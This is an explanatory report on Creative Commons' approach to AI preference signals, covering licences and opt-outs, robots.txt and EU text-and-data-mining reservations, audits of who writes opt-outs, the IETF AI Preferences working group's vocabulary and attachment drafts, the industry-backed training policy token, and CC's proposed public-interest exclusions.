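# Creative Commons, AI preference signals and the IETF AI Preferences working group

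## Why Creative Commons looked for something other than licences and opt-outs

Creative Commons (CC), the nonprofit behind the CC copyright licences, began studying AI preference signals in 2023 because the tools people already had, copyright licences and opt-outs, were both poorly suited to AI training. A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how someone wants AI developers to use content, for instance that they may index a page for search but not train a model on it. The signal does not by itself block access to the content or legally bind anyone. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chartered the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to standardise these signals. CC announced its own framework, CC signals, that June.

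Lawrence Lessig, Hal Abelson and Eric Eldred founded CC in 2001, according to LIMSWiki's *Creative Commons*, and it released its first licences in December 2002. By default, copyright reserves most uses of a work to its owner. A CC licence lets the owner grant everyone some of those uses in advance. All six licences require attribution (BY). Some also rule out commercial use (NonCommercial, NC), rule out sharing adaptations (NoDerivatives, ND), or require shared adaptations to carry the same licence (ShareAlike, SA). CC also has two tools for the public domain. By its own count, people have applied the licences to tens of billions of works.

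### Where a licence stops

A CC licence matters only to someone who needs permission to use the work. Under the licences' own terms, users need not comply with them where an exception to copyright covers the use. Whether the licence on a photograph binds an AI developer therefore depends first on whether copyright restricts the copying involved in training, which varies by country. According to Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), American courts are deciding case by case whether such copying is fair use, the EU has exceptions for text and data mining, and most other countries' rules are largely untested for generative AI. Copyright also does not protect the facts, ideas and general patterns that a model picks up from a work.

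If copyright does restrict the copying, the developer still has to check whether each licence condition applies. In a primer for developers, Creative Commons took the view that the BY, SA and ND terms apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, while NC applies to every use that needs permission. Suppose a company copies two photographs, one under BY-ND and one under BY-NC, into a private training set for a commercial model. If an exception covers the copying, neither licence has any effect. Otherwise, the BY-NC licence does not permit the copying, but the BY-ND licence does, as long as the company never publicly shares the photograph or an adaptation of it.

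This is why CC advises against picking a stricter licence to keep AI developers out. It gave that advice in May 2025 in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) and has since reviewed it. In *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, Harris (2026) announced on 3 September 2026 that CC still recommends using the most flexible licence that meets your goals. According to Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance*, a stricter licence may limit what other people can do with a work without stopping any AI use, and the only way to guarantee that no AI developer uses a work is not to share it.

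The advice seems right as a general rule, but it depends on how widely the exceptions apply, which courts are still deciding. An NC term still has force wherever a developer needs permission, for example in Europe when a rightsholder opts out.

### What robots.txt can express

The commonest opt-out is much older than generative AI. Martijn Koster devised the Robots Exclusion Protocol in 1994 so that people running websites could steer crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, away from parts of a server. The IETF later standardised it as RFC 9309. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, lay down how it works:

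1. The site's operator puts a plain-text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site.
2. A crawler fetches the file and looks for a group of rules headed by its own name, which the crawler's operator has chosen.
3. If no group has that name, the crawler follows the group headed by an asterisk. If there is no such group either, no rules apply to it.
4. Within its group, the crawler compares the address it wants with the paths on the "allow" and "disallow" lines. The longest matching path decides, and an address that matches nothing is open.

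A news site that writes "Disallow: /" under the name GPTBot asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from every page, but makes no request of crawlers it doesn't name.

The rules list crawler names and paths, with no term for a purpose. A site can approximate one only where a company runs separate crawlers for separate jobs. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI at the time used GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for live browsing. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, has one crawler, CCBot, for every use of its archive. Researchers in many fields use that archive and AI developers build training sets from it, so a site must admit or refuse CCBot for all of them together. The protocol also has no rules for what anyone may do with a page once a crawler has fetched it. It can't stop a crawler that ignores it, and the standard describes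 its rules as "not a form of access authorization".

Only someone who controls the server can write the file, and that is often not the author. A photographer who sells through an agency, or a scholar whose article sits in a university repository, depends on what the agency or university puts there. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rightsholders in general. If someone reposts the work on another site, that site's file governs the copy.

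### The European reservation

In the EU, an opt-out can change what the law allows. The 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data to find information such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 covers scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" that use in an appropriate manner. For online content, this means the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

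In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice is considering whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical in that case but addressed them anyway. Szpunar took the view that training involves reproducing works, and that the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions, gives no reason to read the mining exception differently. The opinion advises the Court but does not bind it.

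National laws and courts also differ on what counts as a valid reservation. Lawenda (2026) compared five national laws in *Who sets the consent signal?* and found that Germany recognises an online reservation only if it is machine-readable, Poland also asks for metadata, and Slovakia does not specify a form. A Budapest appeal court, in a case about search indexing, treated robots.txt as a machine-readable objection, while an Amsterdam court held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the European Commission plans to publish a list of agreed opt-out formats and review it at least every two years. It had not published the list by October 2026.

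One candidate is the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) designed with Article 4 in mind. *TDM Reservation Protocol Version 1.0, Semantic vocabulary* (Le Meur, 2024) defines its two properties. "Reservation" is 1 if the rightsholder reserves mining rights and 0 if not. "Policy" links to a document that can give a contact and licence terms. A publisher can put these properties in a file on the server, in the HTTP header that accompanies each page or image, or in a tag inside the page (W3C, *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group*).

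A TDMRep reservation can specify a purpose, which robots.txt cannot do, and the group required that a reservation should not affect how search engines index a page. But like robots.txt, TDMRep depends on the rightsholder controlling the place where the work appears. W3C's requirements refer to each web resource that the rightsholder "controls", and the tag inside a page does not cover images or video embedded there. In an August 2022 exchange with Rosenthol of Adobe on the group's mailing list, someone described a reader who downloads a PDF from a site where the rightsholder has reserved mining rights, then reposts it on a platform the rightsholder does not own. Slides from CHORUS (2025), a publishing-industry nonprofit, outline a partial remedy, embedding the reservation in the PDF's metadata so that it stays with the file.

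CC's position is that publishing under a CC licence does not amount to a reservation. Lazarova, Margoni and colleagues gave two reasons in *Creative Commons Statement on the Opt-Out Exception Regime* (17 December 2021). First, the licences do not apply to uses that an exception covers, so none of their terms, including NC and ND, can override the exception. Second, CC designed the licences to permit more than default copyright does, so reading them as an extra restriction would contradict their purpose.

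The statement also covers rightsholders who reserve their rights separately from the licence. The reservation removes the Article 4 exception, so the miner needs permission again and the licence terms apply. A company could then mine a BY-NC work only for non-commercial purposes. The reservation doesn't affect research mining under Article 3. By the same reasoning, reserving rights in a plain CC BY work would achieve little, since that licence already permits commercial copying with attribution. All this is CC's reading of its own licences, and a court could disagree. On that reading, though, European law gives very little help to a person who shares openly and objects only to some AI uses.

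CC still sees a use for opt-outs as a legal mechanism, but it objects to their being the only choice. In *Key Issues* (2026), it told the Commission in October 2026 that opt-outs had no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt were not being respected. It proposed a standard and an EU registry.

### From consultations to a position paper

Creative Commons first set out the idea of preference signals in an August 2023 blog post, after consulting its community about generative AI. It reported that people wanted different things. Some cared about what the AI was for. They might accept a tool that helps edit a new picture but object to one that imitates a named artist, or object only when someone sells the imitation as the artist's own work. Others cared whether a researcher, a nonprofit or a company built the system. Many developers said they would readily follow a clear signal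 if they had one.

The post was ambivalent about signals. They might persuade people to keep sharing work that they would otherwise take off the web. But if people used them mainly to refuse, the commons (the stock of works that anyone can use and build on) would shrink. CC had always resisted restricting particular uses in its licences, because it thought such restrictions tend to block good uses along with bad ones. It concluded that signals could only be part of an answer. It also asked whether the rightsholder or the artist who made the work should set a signal, and how anyone could check that the right person had done so.

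In June 2024 CC held a workshop on the idea at New York University. Creative Commons published six highlights from it that August:

- CC is a global movement and so well placed to work out what sharing means alongside generative AI.
- The task amounts to defining a new social contract for the digital commons, with options between opting in and opting out.
- Signals might communicate values, and they should support informed consent by creators and users alike.
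- Protecting artists is the most obvious use, but it need not conflict with strengthening the commons. People may also want looser terms from others than they would grant themselves.
- Labels for human-made work deserve thought as well as labels for AI-made work, partly because many people see AI as a labour issue.
- AI should serve the public, and large companies should provide a public benefit in exchange for training on creators' content.

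Sample signals ranged from "Don't train" to a request that developers disclose their training or run it on renewable energy.

Creative Commons (2024) made its argument most fully in a position paper submitted on 2 August 2024 to a workshop on AI controls held by the Internet Architecture Board, a body linked to the IETF. In CC's view, the benefits of open sharing had generally outweighed the risk that someone would use a CC-licensed work in a way its creator disliked. With generative AI, however, unforeseen uses happen at scale and bring creators neither money nor reputation. "Arguably, copyright is not the right framework" for setting the rules here, CC wrote, and since its licences rest on copyright, they are not the right tools for limiting training. It called broad opt-outs "blunt instruments" because they reduce a range of wishes to yes or no. It also held that robots.txt often contradicts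 a site's terms of service and is poorly suited to a shared public good. CC wanted a set of signals that would sit beside the licences and offer a range of choices. These would not be legally enforceable, at least for the time being, but would work by supplying a vocabulary and building norms.

The use cases in the paper show how wide that range would have to be. One creator wants no part in any training corpus, another wants a share of the profits, and others want attribution or anonymity. Some want an organisation they trust to choose for them, and some want a say each time the use changes. One would allow training that saves lives but not training that takes them. A short code can express a refusal that a developer can act on, but sharing profits needs a contract. A developer training a general-purpose model cannot know whether it will save lives, so no signal could settle that condition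 at the time of training.

CC left open whom AI controls are meant to serve, and whether blunt opt-outs mostly benefit large rightsholders, who could use them as a bargaining position, and technology companies rich enough to pay for licences. It also left open whether a creator can withdraw a signal later, and whether it is reasonable to opt out completely while publishing on the internet. The paper has less on why a developer who ignores a simple refusal would honour a subtler request. The case for norms relies largely on the goodwill that developers expressed in the consultations, and CC's complaint of October 2026 suggests that this goodwill has been inconsistent.

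Like CC, Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI dislike the yes-or-no choice, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. CC starts from sharing, whereas they would have developers assume that every rightsholder has refused, and have systems check for conditional permission each time a user asks for an output. That would give rightsholders finer control than a training-time signal.

### Who writes the opt-outs

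Two large studies provide evidence on CC's complaints about robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues published the older one in July 2024, and its totals are now out of date. They took three public training corpora, selected the roughly 4,000 web domains that supplied the most text, and added a random sample of 10,000 domains. They then used the Internet Archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. Among the large domains, the share of text on sites that fully barred at least one of the tracked crawlers rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in one year.

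The audit supports the charge of inconsistency. Of the top 2,000 domains, 51.2% had restrictive terms of service but only 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt. In the random sample the figures were 15.7% and 3.4%. Part of the gap exists because terms can forbid commercial reuse or competing services, and robots.txt cannot express either restriction. Other findings look more like mistakes. About 4.5% of sites barred crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own but left out the name of its actual crawler. In one of the corpora, sites supplying 25.9% of the text from the largest domains barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 4.1% for Meta's. Longpre and colleagues thought site administrators probably did not know about the less famous companies' crawlers or could not keep up with them. They proposed a protocol for specifying how others may use a page instead of who may fetch it,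 and CC asked for something similar a few weeks later.

They read robots.txt as evidence of what website administrators intend. In a study of November 2026, Lawenda examined whether the administrators had written the files themselves. The study covers every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in Common Crawl's lists for July to September 2026 (the Polish list also drew on other sources), a total of 3,445,751 reachable sites. Lawenda crawled them in October and collected each site's robots.txt, TDMRep signals and similar statements. Lawenda also counted Content Signals, lines such as "ai-train=no" that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025 as an addition to robots.txt. To work out where each opt-out came from, Lawenda compared the files with one another and with the templates that web platforms and hosting companies use.

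Only 45,837 sites opt out, ranging from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs rely mainly on crawler rules or Content Signals. TDMRep, the format designed for the purpose, is the main mechanism for at most 1.73%. Defaults set by a platform or host account for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak one and 15% to 20% on the others. The shop platform Shoptet produces most of the Czech and Slovak total, and without its template the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the opt-out to its shops in one release between August and September 2026.

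Much depends on whether the owner has to do anything:

| Platform | Setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Opts out unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Opts out unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Customer must switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.19% |

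A merchant who leaves a default setting alone may agree with it or may never have seen it, and Lawenda did not survey owners to find out which. These figures are therefore hard to read as the considered wishes of two very different groups of site owners, and the absence of an opt-out is poor evidence of consent.

However, the lists miss many sites that block Common Crawl's own crawler. In a random sample of 10,000 names from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, and defaults made up only 30% of those opt-outs. The opt-out rate on the Slovak list was 2.94%. In Germany, 58% of opt-outs are in robots.txt files that match no template and no other site's file, although 43% of such files across the study looked machine-generated. Popular sites opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. A big newspaper's robots.txt therefore probably reflects the newspaper's own decision.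 Many of the defaults belong to online shops rather than to the artists and scholars CC had in mind.

Even when a site's owner writes the file with care, it records the owner's decision, which may not be the author's. The law may still treat it as the author's. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a dispute over a photograph in an AI training dataset, Hamburg's higher regional court attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency held its rights under a contract with him. It is still unclear whether a platform's default counts as its customer's reservation in the same way. The legal standing of 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, and of 30% of those in the Slovak registry sample, depends on the answer.

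## How the IETF's AI preferences drafts work and where they stand

The Internet Architecture Board held its workshop on AI crawlers, to which CC sent its position paper, in September 2024. The IETF proposed a working group on the subject two months later and approved its charter on 7 January 2025, according to the group history in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Alissa Cooper, executive director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the work began partly because the EU was then developing a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models.

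Under its IETF charter, the group must produce a vocabulary for stating preferences, one or more ways of attaching those statements to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting statements. It must not work on enforcing preferences, authenticating crawlers, setting up registries of preferences or auditing AI training. The group can therefore supply the terms for purposes that robots.txt lacks, but it can't provide a way to check whether the right person set a preference, which CC had asked about in 2023, or whether anyone followed it.

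The working group put the vocabulary and the method for attaching it to content in separate drafts so that other organizations can use the same vocabulary in formats they control, such as the metadata inside a news photograph.

### The three categories of use

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use. It defines an "asset" as any digital file or stream of data. Paul Keller works at the think tank Open Future and Martin Thomson at Mozilla. Version -08, dated 14 September 2026, was still the newest on 28 November, and it opens with a warning that its contents "do not reflect consensus".

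| Category | Label | Definition | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | train-ai | Using an asset to change the parameters that a generative AI model has learned | Training models that people use only for non-generative tasks |
| AI use | ai-use | Using an asset as input to a generative AI model, unless the user directly provided the asset | Anything that counts as AI training |
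| Search | search | Using an asset in an application whose main purpose is to select assets and direct users to them | Summaries, and results with no link to the original |

If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on a website's recipes, that is training. If the chatbot later fetches one of those recipes to answer a question about dinner, that is AI use. If a search engine lists the recipe with a link and a few lines to help the reader judge whether it is relevant, that is search. The engine may also translate those lines or read them aloud.

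The search category overrides the other two. A site that allows search also allows the search company to train AI models on its pages, as long as the company uses those models only to produce the kind of search results the category permits. Without a rule like this, a site that refused training could hardly appear in a modern search engine. But the site's owner has to trust the company not to use the models outside its search product.

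A company may train a spam filter on the recipes regardless of the site's train-ai preference, because a model used only for classification does not count as generative. The group has not settled whether pasting a recipe's web address into a chatbot counts as providing the recipe "directly". If it does, the site's AI use preference doesn't apply.

For each category, a recipient arrives at one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. The value is unknown when the site has stated no preference or has made a mistake in stating one. Keller and Thomson let recipients choose their own default for unknown values. The only valid settings are "y" and "n", so a site that writes "train-ai=no" has stated no preference, and a capital letter in any label voids the whole statement. Longpre and colleagues found mistakes in existing robots.txt files, so silent errors of this sort seem likely.

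A recipient may find several statements about the same asset. Unless it has some other way to resolve a conflict, it takes each category in turn:

1. If any statement disallows the use, the use is disallowed.
2. Otherwise, if any statement allows it, it is allowed.
3. Otherwise, the preference is unknown.

If a publisher has licensed its archive to an AI company for training, the licence will probably override a refusal in the publisher's robots.txt.

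### A worked example

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) gives a website two places to state its AI usage preferences. One is a new Content-Usage line in robots.txt, which can apply to the whole site or to a path. The other is a Content-Usage header that the server sends with an individual page or file. Version -05 of this draft is dated 19 August 2026. Gary Illyes works at Google.

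Suppose the recipe site has this robots.txt file:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The owner is happy for AI developers to train on one essay, at /essays/bread, so the server sends that page with the header "Content-Usage: train-ai=y, search=y". A crawler that has no group of its own in the file would proceed as follows:

1. It checks the Allow and Disallow lines. It may fetch the essay but nothing under /drafts/. The site's usage preferences do not extend to pages that the crawler may not fetch.
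2. From robots.txt it learns that the site disallows training. AI use and search are unknown.
3. From the header it learns that the site allows training and search. AI use is again unknown.
4. It combines the two. Training is disallowed, search is allowed and AI use is unknown.

The owner's permission to train has had no effect because a header can add a refusal, or state a preference where robots.txt states none, but can't override a refusal in robots.txt. To exempt the essay, the owner has to add a second line to the robots.txt file, "Content-Usage: /essays/bread train-ai=y". The rule with the longest matching path in that file applies, so robots.txt and the header would then both allow training on the essay.

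Even if the owner never adds that line, the company running the crawler may still put the essay in a search index and train a ranking model on it. It may also give the essay to a chatbot as source material, because the site has stated nothing about AI use. As far as the standard goes, it may even train a generative model on the essay. Keller and Thomson write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences", and they leave any duty to do so to law and contract.

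The preferences that apply to a page are those in the robots.txt file when the crawler fetched the page, so a refusal added today does not apply to copies that companies already hold. A site that already has separate groups for GPTBot and a dozen other crawlers would also have to repeat the Content-Usage line in each group.

An author who doesn't control the server can't use robots.txt or the HTTP header to state a preference. Illyes and Thomson expect that embedding the preference in the content file would be effective, since every copy would then include it. They don't define a method, because images, audio and documents might each need a different one, and plain text has no standard place for metadata.

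### Why the work ran late

The charter originally scheduled both drafts to go to the IETF's steering group for publication in August 2025. The working group missed that date largely because it could not agree on how to handle uses after training, such as a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question. Open Future (2026) describes two positions that "proved to be irreconcilable". The editors kept a broad category in the draft anyway, calling it first "ai-inference" and then "ai-use".

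The chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, then issued a last call, the final round of comments before a working group sends a document onward. *WG Last Call* (Needham, 2025) was one of the replies, sent by the BBC on 18 September 2025, the day the last call closed. The last call failed, and five days after it closed, the group's area director moved both milestones to August 2026. In their IETF slides for the October meeting, the chairs recalled "strong momentum" after an earlier meeting in Brussels. Many new participants had joined since then, and it had only now become clear how deep the disagreements went.

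At the October meeting in Zürich, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025), discussion moved from categories based on what goes into an AI system to categories based on what comes out. A proposed "AI output" category would have focused on results an outsider can observe. Participants also argued over a single top-level category covering all automated processing. Supporters wanted to cover uses nobody had foreseen, while opponents feared unintended consequences. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the next meeting that November, describes the group as "back to square one".

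The working group responded by narrowing its proposal. The version that Keller and Thomson (2025) published in December had only two categories, one for producing foundation models (large general-purpose models) and one for search. At an IETF (2026) meeting in March, Nottingham said the group had removed many of the contentious terms, and the chairs described their aim as a "Minimum Viable Product". By then, the "AI output" idea had attracted criticism. Nottingham also reported a worry that sites opting out of training would be excluded from search results, since essentially all search now relies on AI.

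The use of content after training remained an issue. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) records that two participants at the three-day meeting cited data indicating that crawling for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic and hurting small publishers. They also worried about damage to publishers' reputations when a chatbot credits them with a garbled "Frankenstein" recipe. Another participant objected that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. That objection is stronger where a law makes the otherwise voluntary signals binding.

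The definition of training has also changed. In April a poll of the room strongly favoured a broad definition covering AI models in general, and the group agreed to drop references to "weights" and "parameters", which it thought might create loopholes. Five months later, version -08 covers only generative models and refers to their "learned parameters". One argument for the broad definition had been that a company could train a model for a non-generative purpose and later use it to generate content. Keller and Thomson partly address this by basing the exemption on how people use a model, whatever its designers intended. But a model's use can change after training, and the draft has no remedy for that.

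*「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) points out that version -08 also brought back ai-use as a separate category. That version came three weeks after another meeting in late August. In November, Cooper judged that the group had made progress on training and had mostly settled search for now, but was still arguing over AI use. The list of reasons for ignoring a preference, which bears on CC's proposed exclusions, had disappeared since December.

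Both drafts missed the August 2026 milestones. The attachment draft had expired before Illyes and Thomson revived it that month. Versions -08 and -05 were still the newest in the days after the IETF's 127th meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November.

### The policy token

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that isn't in either of the working group's two drafts. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had described it in an Internet-Draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The draft keeps the grammar of robots.txt but puts a "policy token", a word standing for a purpose, where a crawler's name would normally go, with ordinary rules beneath it. A "Disallow: /" line under the training token is a request not to train on anything on the site, but it doesn't stop a crawler from fetching pages for other purposes.

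Cloudflare's Content Signals are a third way to put the same refusal in robots.txt.

| Scheme | Lines refusing AI training | Other uses it covers | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment draft | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, inside a crawler group | AI use, search | Adopted by AIPREF, unfinished |
| Policy token draft | `User-Agent: [training token]`, then `Disallow: /` | None | Individual draft |
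| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` | AI input, search | Cloudflare's own scheme, also submitted as an individual draft in October 2025 |

Cloudflare's labels are easy to confuse with the working group's. A crawler following the vocabulary draft would ignore Cloudflare's "ai-train" because the draft's label is "train-ai".

The token can be adopted faster because many existing crawlers can read a robots.txt group, whereas their operators would have to add support for the Content-Usage line. It also lets site owners refuse every participating company at once, instead of having to keep adding crawlers to a list.

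However, the refusal covers different uses at different companies. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply the token to grounding in Gemini, which means using web pages to support the model's answers. The group's vocabulary puts grounding in a separate category, AI use. A recipe site therefore cannot use the token alone to let Gemini cite it while refusing training. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their refusal unless they switch. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI limits its promise to the training of foundation models. It calls the effort voluntary, expects to implement it "in the coming months", and will keep its existing crawler controls.

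Cooper points out that Kelley's draft has no formal status. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group may adopt Kelley's, merge it into the attachment draft or do neither. Cooper thinks this may hardly matter, because all four companies have committed to support the token by 2027. If enough sites add it, it becomes the de facto standard whatever happens to the official drafts. Cooper also notes that OpenAI, which presented the announcement as strengthening its "continued participation" in the IETF discussions, had contributed very little to them.

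The other criticism is that Kelley's token draft leaves out search. Google and Microsoft together represent almost the whole web search market, and Kelley could have used the vocabulary draft's definition of search, as he did its definition of training. Cooper argues that the companies could have made it simple for sites to declare "search: yes; AI training: no", but chose a signal that covers only the second half. The token draft also leaves out AI use, which is now the industry's main interest. Omitting search seems less serious in one respect, because refusing training under the token does not itself block a search crawler. But publishers worried that companies would penalise them for refusing, and an explicit search preference would have addressed that worry. The outcome is also awkward for CC, because the first signal to win support from all four companies is a plain refusal, the kind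 of opt-out CC had called a blunt instrument.

### What the signals can gain from European law

None of these signals has legal force of its own, but they may gain some in the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. According to Cooper, its signatories include most of the largest American and European model companies, and they commit to follow the machine-readable preferences that sites express, including refusals in robots.txt. The Act still requires companies that have not signed to respect reservations under Article 4 of the copyright directive.

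A given signal may not count as such a reservation. Article 4 concerns text and data mining in general, while train-ai covers only the training of generative models. A site that writes only "train-ai=n" has, on a plain reading, objected to that kind of mining and no other. Keller and Thomson also note that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the server is its source. As with platform defaults, this leaves open whether the preference was expressed on the rightsholder's behalf.

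The working group has tried to stay out of this. In April one participant proposed that a website's terms of use should legally prevail over its preference signals. Others replied that the law differs between countries and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal instruments. The draft keeps neutral wording, under which stating a preference is "without prejudice to applicable laws", including the exceptions to copyright. The European Commission's planned list of agreed opt-out formats may therefore have more influence than either draft on which of these lines an AI company has to obey in Europe.

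## The public-interest exclusions that Creative Commons proposed to the IETF

The IETF's vocabulary draft sorts uses by what someone does with a page, regardless of who they are. A site that disallows AI training therefore disallows it for a national library as well as for OpenAI. In April 2026 CC asked the AIPREF working group to add four public-interest exclusions, meaning uses to which a site's stated preferences would not apply. The group has adopted none of them, and it has also deleted the milder passage on public-interest uses from its own draft.

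### Creative Commons in the working group

Timid Robot Zehta, CC's director of technology, has been its main voice in the group. In *AI Processing*, a mailing-list exchange of 2 September, Zehta (2025) proposed narrowing the vocabulary's disputed top category from "automated processing" to "AI processing" to reduce the risk of unintended consequences. Eric Rescorla, another participant, doubted that this would change much, because the draft defined AI so broadly. Rescorla also asked how refusing all processing of a folder differed from telling crawlers to stay out of it. Zehta answered that many scripts download pages without using AI, and that a crawling rule covers collection while a preference covers what happens to the data afterwards.

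Two months later Zehta complained that nobody had discussed the proposal in substance, and called the choice between keeping the broad category and deleting it a false dichotomy. Alissa Cooper thought the idea was worth exploring. Levy (2025) agreed in *-04 drafts for evaluation*, but warned that refusing all AI processing would probably still block most search and crawling. The editors deleted the category in December.

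In March 2026, Zehta said the group had mostly discussed access to content and might also need to document how preferences are passed along with content to people who obtain it later (IETF, *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2026). Martin Thomson, one of the editors, agreed to open an issue on this. Version -08 of the vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson, includes a passage saying that anyone who distributes a trained model should pass on the preferences attached to its training material. The passage covers models but not datasets, and the group has not decided whether to keep it.

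Zehta had the most success at the April meeting in Toronto. The IETF minutes list Zehta in a lunchtime subgroup on the definition of training and, the next day, among those who favoured the broad definition. Participants backed that definition, but the editors later narrowed it. Zehta also argued for the exclusions at the meeting.

### The four exclusions

*AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (Zehta, 2026) proposes one new section for the vocabulary. Zehta submitted it as an individual draft on 6 April and revised it on 22 April, six days after the Toronto meeting ended.

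| Excluded use | Who may rely on it | Condition | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious content | Anyone | None | A site that accepts uploads develops a tool to detect harmful content under its terms of use |
| Internationalisation, localisation and accessibility tools | Any end user | Accessibility tools must aid people with accessibility needs | Someone uses software that produces captions |
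| Public archiving | Organisations | They preserve the preferences that sites have expressed | An archive improves its metadata |
| Analysis and research | Cultural heritage institutions, and not-for-profit research or educational organisations | None beyond the type of organisation | A heritage body makes historical web collections easier to search |

Zehta does not define "malicious content", "public archiving" or "research". The term "end user" clearly covers a deaf person who captions a video, but it may not cover a charity that captions videos for deaf people. The December 2025 vocabulary text, by contrast, had mentioned organisations working on their behalf.

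Suppose a site writes "train-ai=n" in its robots.txt and states no other preference. Four users then want its pages.

Suppose a video platform wants to train an upload filter on the site's pages. The exclusion is open to anyone, including businesses. It is less clear what the filter may look for, because the rule refers to malicious content while the example refers to whatever is harmful under the platform's own terms. A nudity filter might fit the example but not the rule. Under version -08, the platform hardly needs the exclusion, since the AI training category already leaves out models used only as classifiers. The platform would need the exclusion if it also used the model to write fake scam messages for testing the filter.

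A web archive that copies the site and displays the copies isn't training anything, so the refusal doesn't affect it. If the archive trains a generative model on those copies to write catalogue descriptions, Zehta's example about metadata suggests that the exclusion applies, as long as the archive preserves the site's preferences. Zehta doesn't say whether storing the old robots.txt file beside the copies is enough, or whether the archive must also give that file to everyone who downloads them. The answer would matter a good deal to AI developers who train on Common Crawl's archive.

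**A university training a model.** A not-for-profit university is the right kind of organisation, but its purpose may not qualify. Training a model to study how dialects change looks like research, unlike training one to answer students' questions about parking. Zehta leaves open whether the university may release a research model for anyone to use. An older text, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (editors' copy, August 2025), was clearer on the main point because it gave the example of an educational institution that ignores a refusal of AI training so that scholars can develop or use research tools. CC's draft has no such example.

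A company that trains on the university's dataset is neither a heritage institution nor a not-for-profit body, so the site's refusal still covers it. But the company may never learn of the refusal. CC's wording requires archives, but not researchers, to preserve preferences, so the university could publish the pages without recording the site's refusal. The company would then treat the preference as unknown and apply whatever default it liked. Extending the archives' condition to researchers would close much of this gap. Its absence from the draft is odd, because Zehta had raised the problem of downstream users a month earlier.

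The gap would be harder to close if the university published a trained model instead of a dataset. *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii, Bailey and Levy, 2025) points out that a model can't set aside part of its training data depending on whether its user has a commercial purpose. The company might at least learn of the preferences through the passage in version -08 on passing them along with a model. Nobody has settled whether that passage would apply to a university whose training was exempt from those preferences.

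### What an exclusion would add

Zehta gives two reasons for Creative Commons' proposal: explicit exclusions would strengthen the position of public-interest users by giving them certainty, and would balance those users' needs against the agency of people who hold content. On 13 May 2026, Creative Commons argued that people who want to keep AI companies out use tools such as bot blocking, paid access and stricter licences, which treat all machine use the same and also obstruct research, preservation and accessibility. It therefore wants "carefully scoped" opt-outs, and wants any legislation on opt-outs to protect the same uses.

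Since nobody has to follow a preference, it isn't obvious why anyone needs an exclusion from one. In the December 2025 version of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson already listed priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, safety, research and preservation. They gave four examples of users who might do so: people with accessibility needs, a heritage organisation, an educational institution and a website that accepts uploads. CC's draft reuses three of these examples almost word for word, but it excludes a library from a site's refusal, whereas the December text applies the refusal to the library and lets it decide whether to disregard it.

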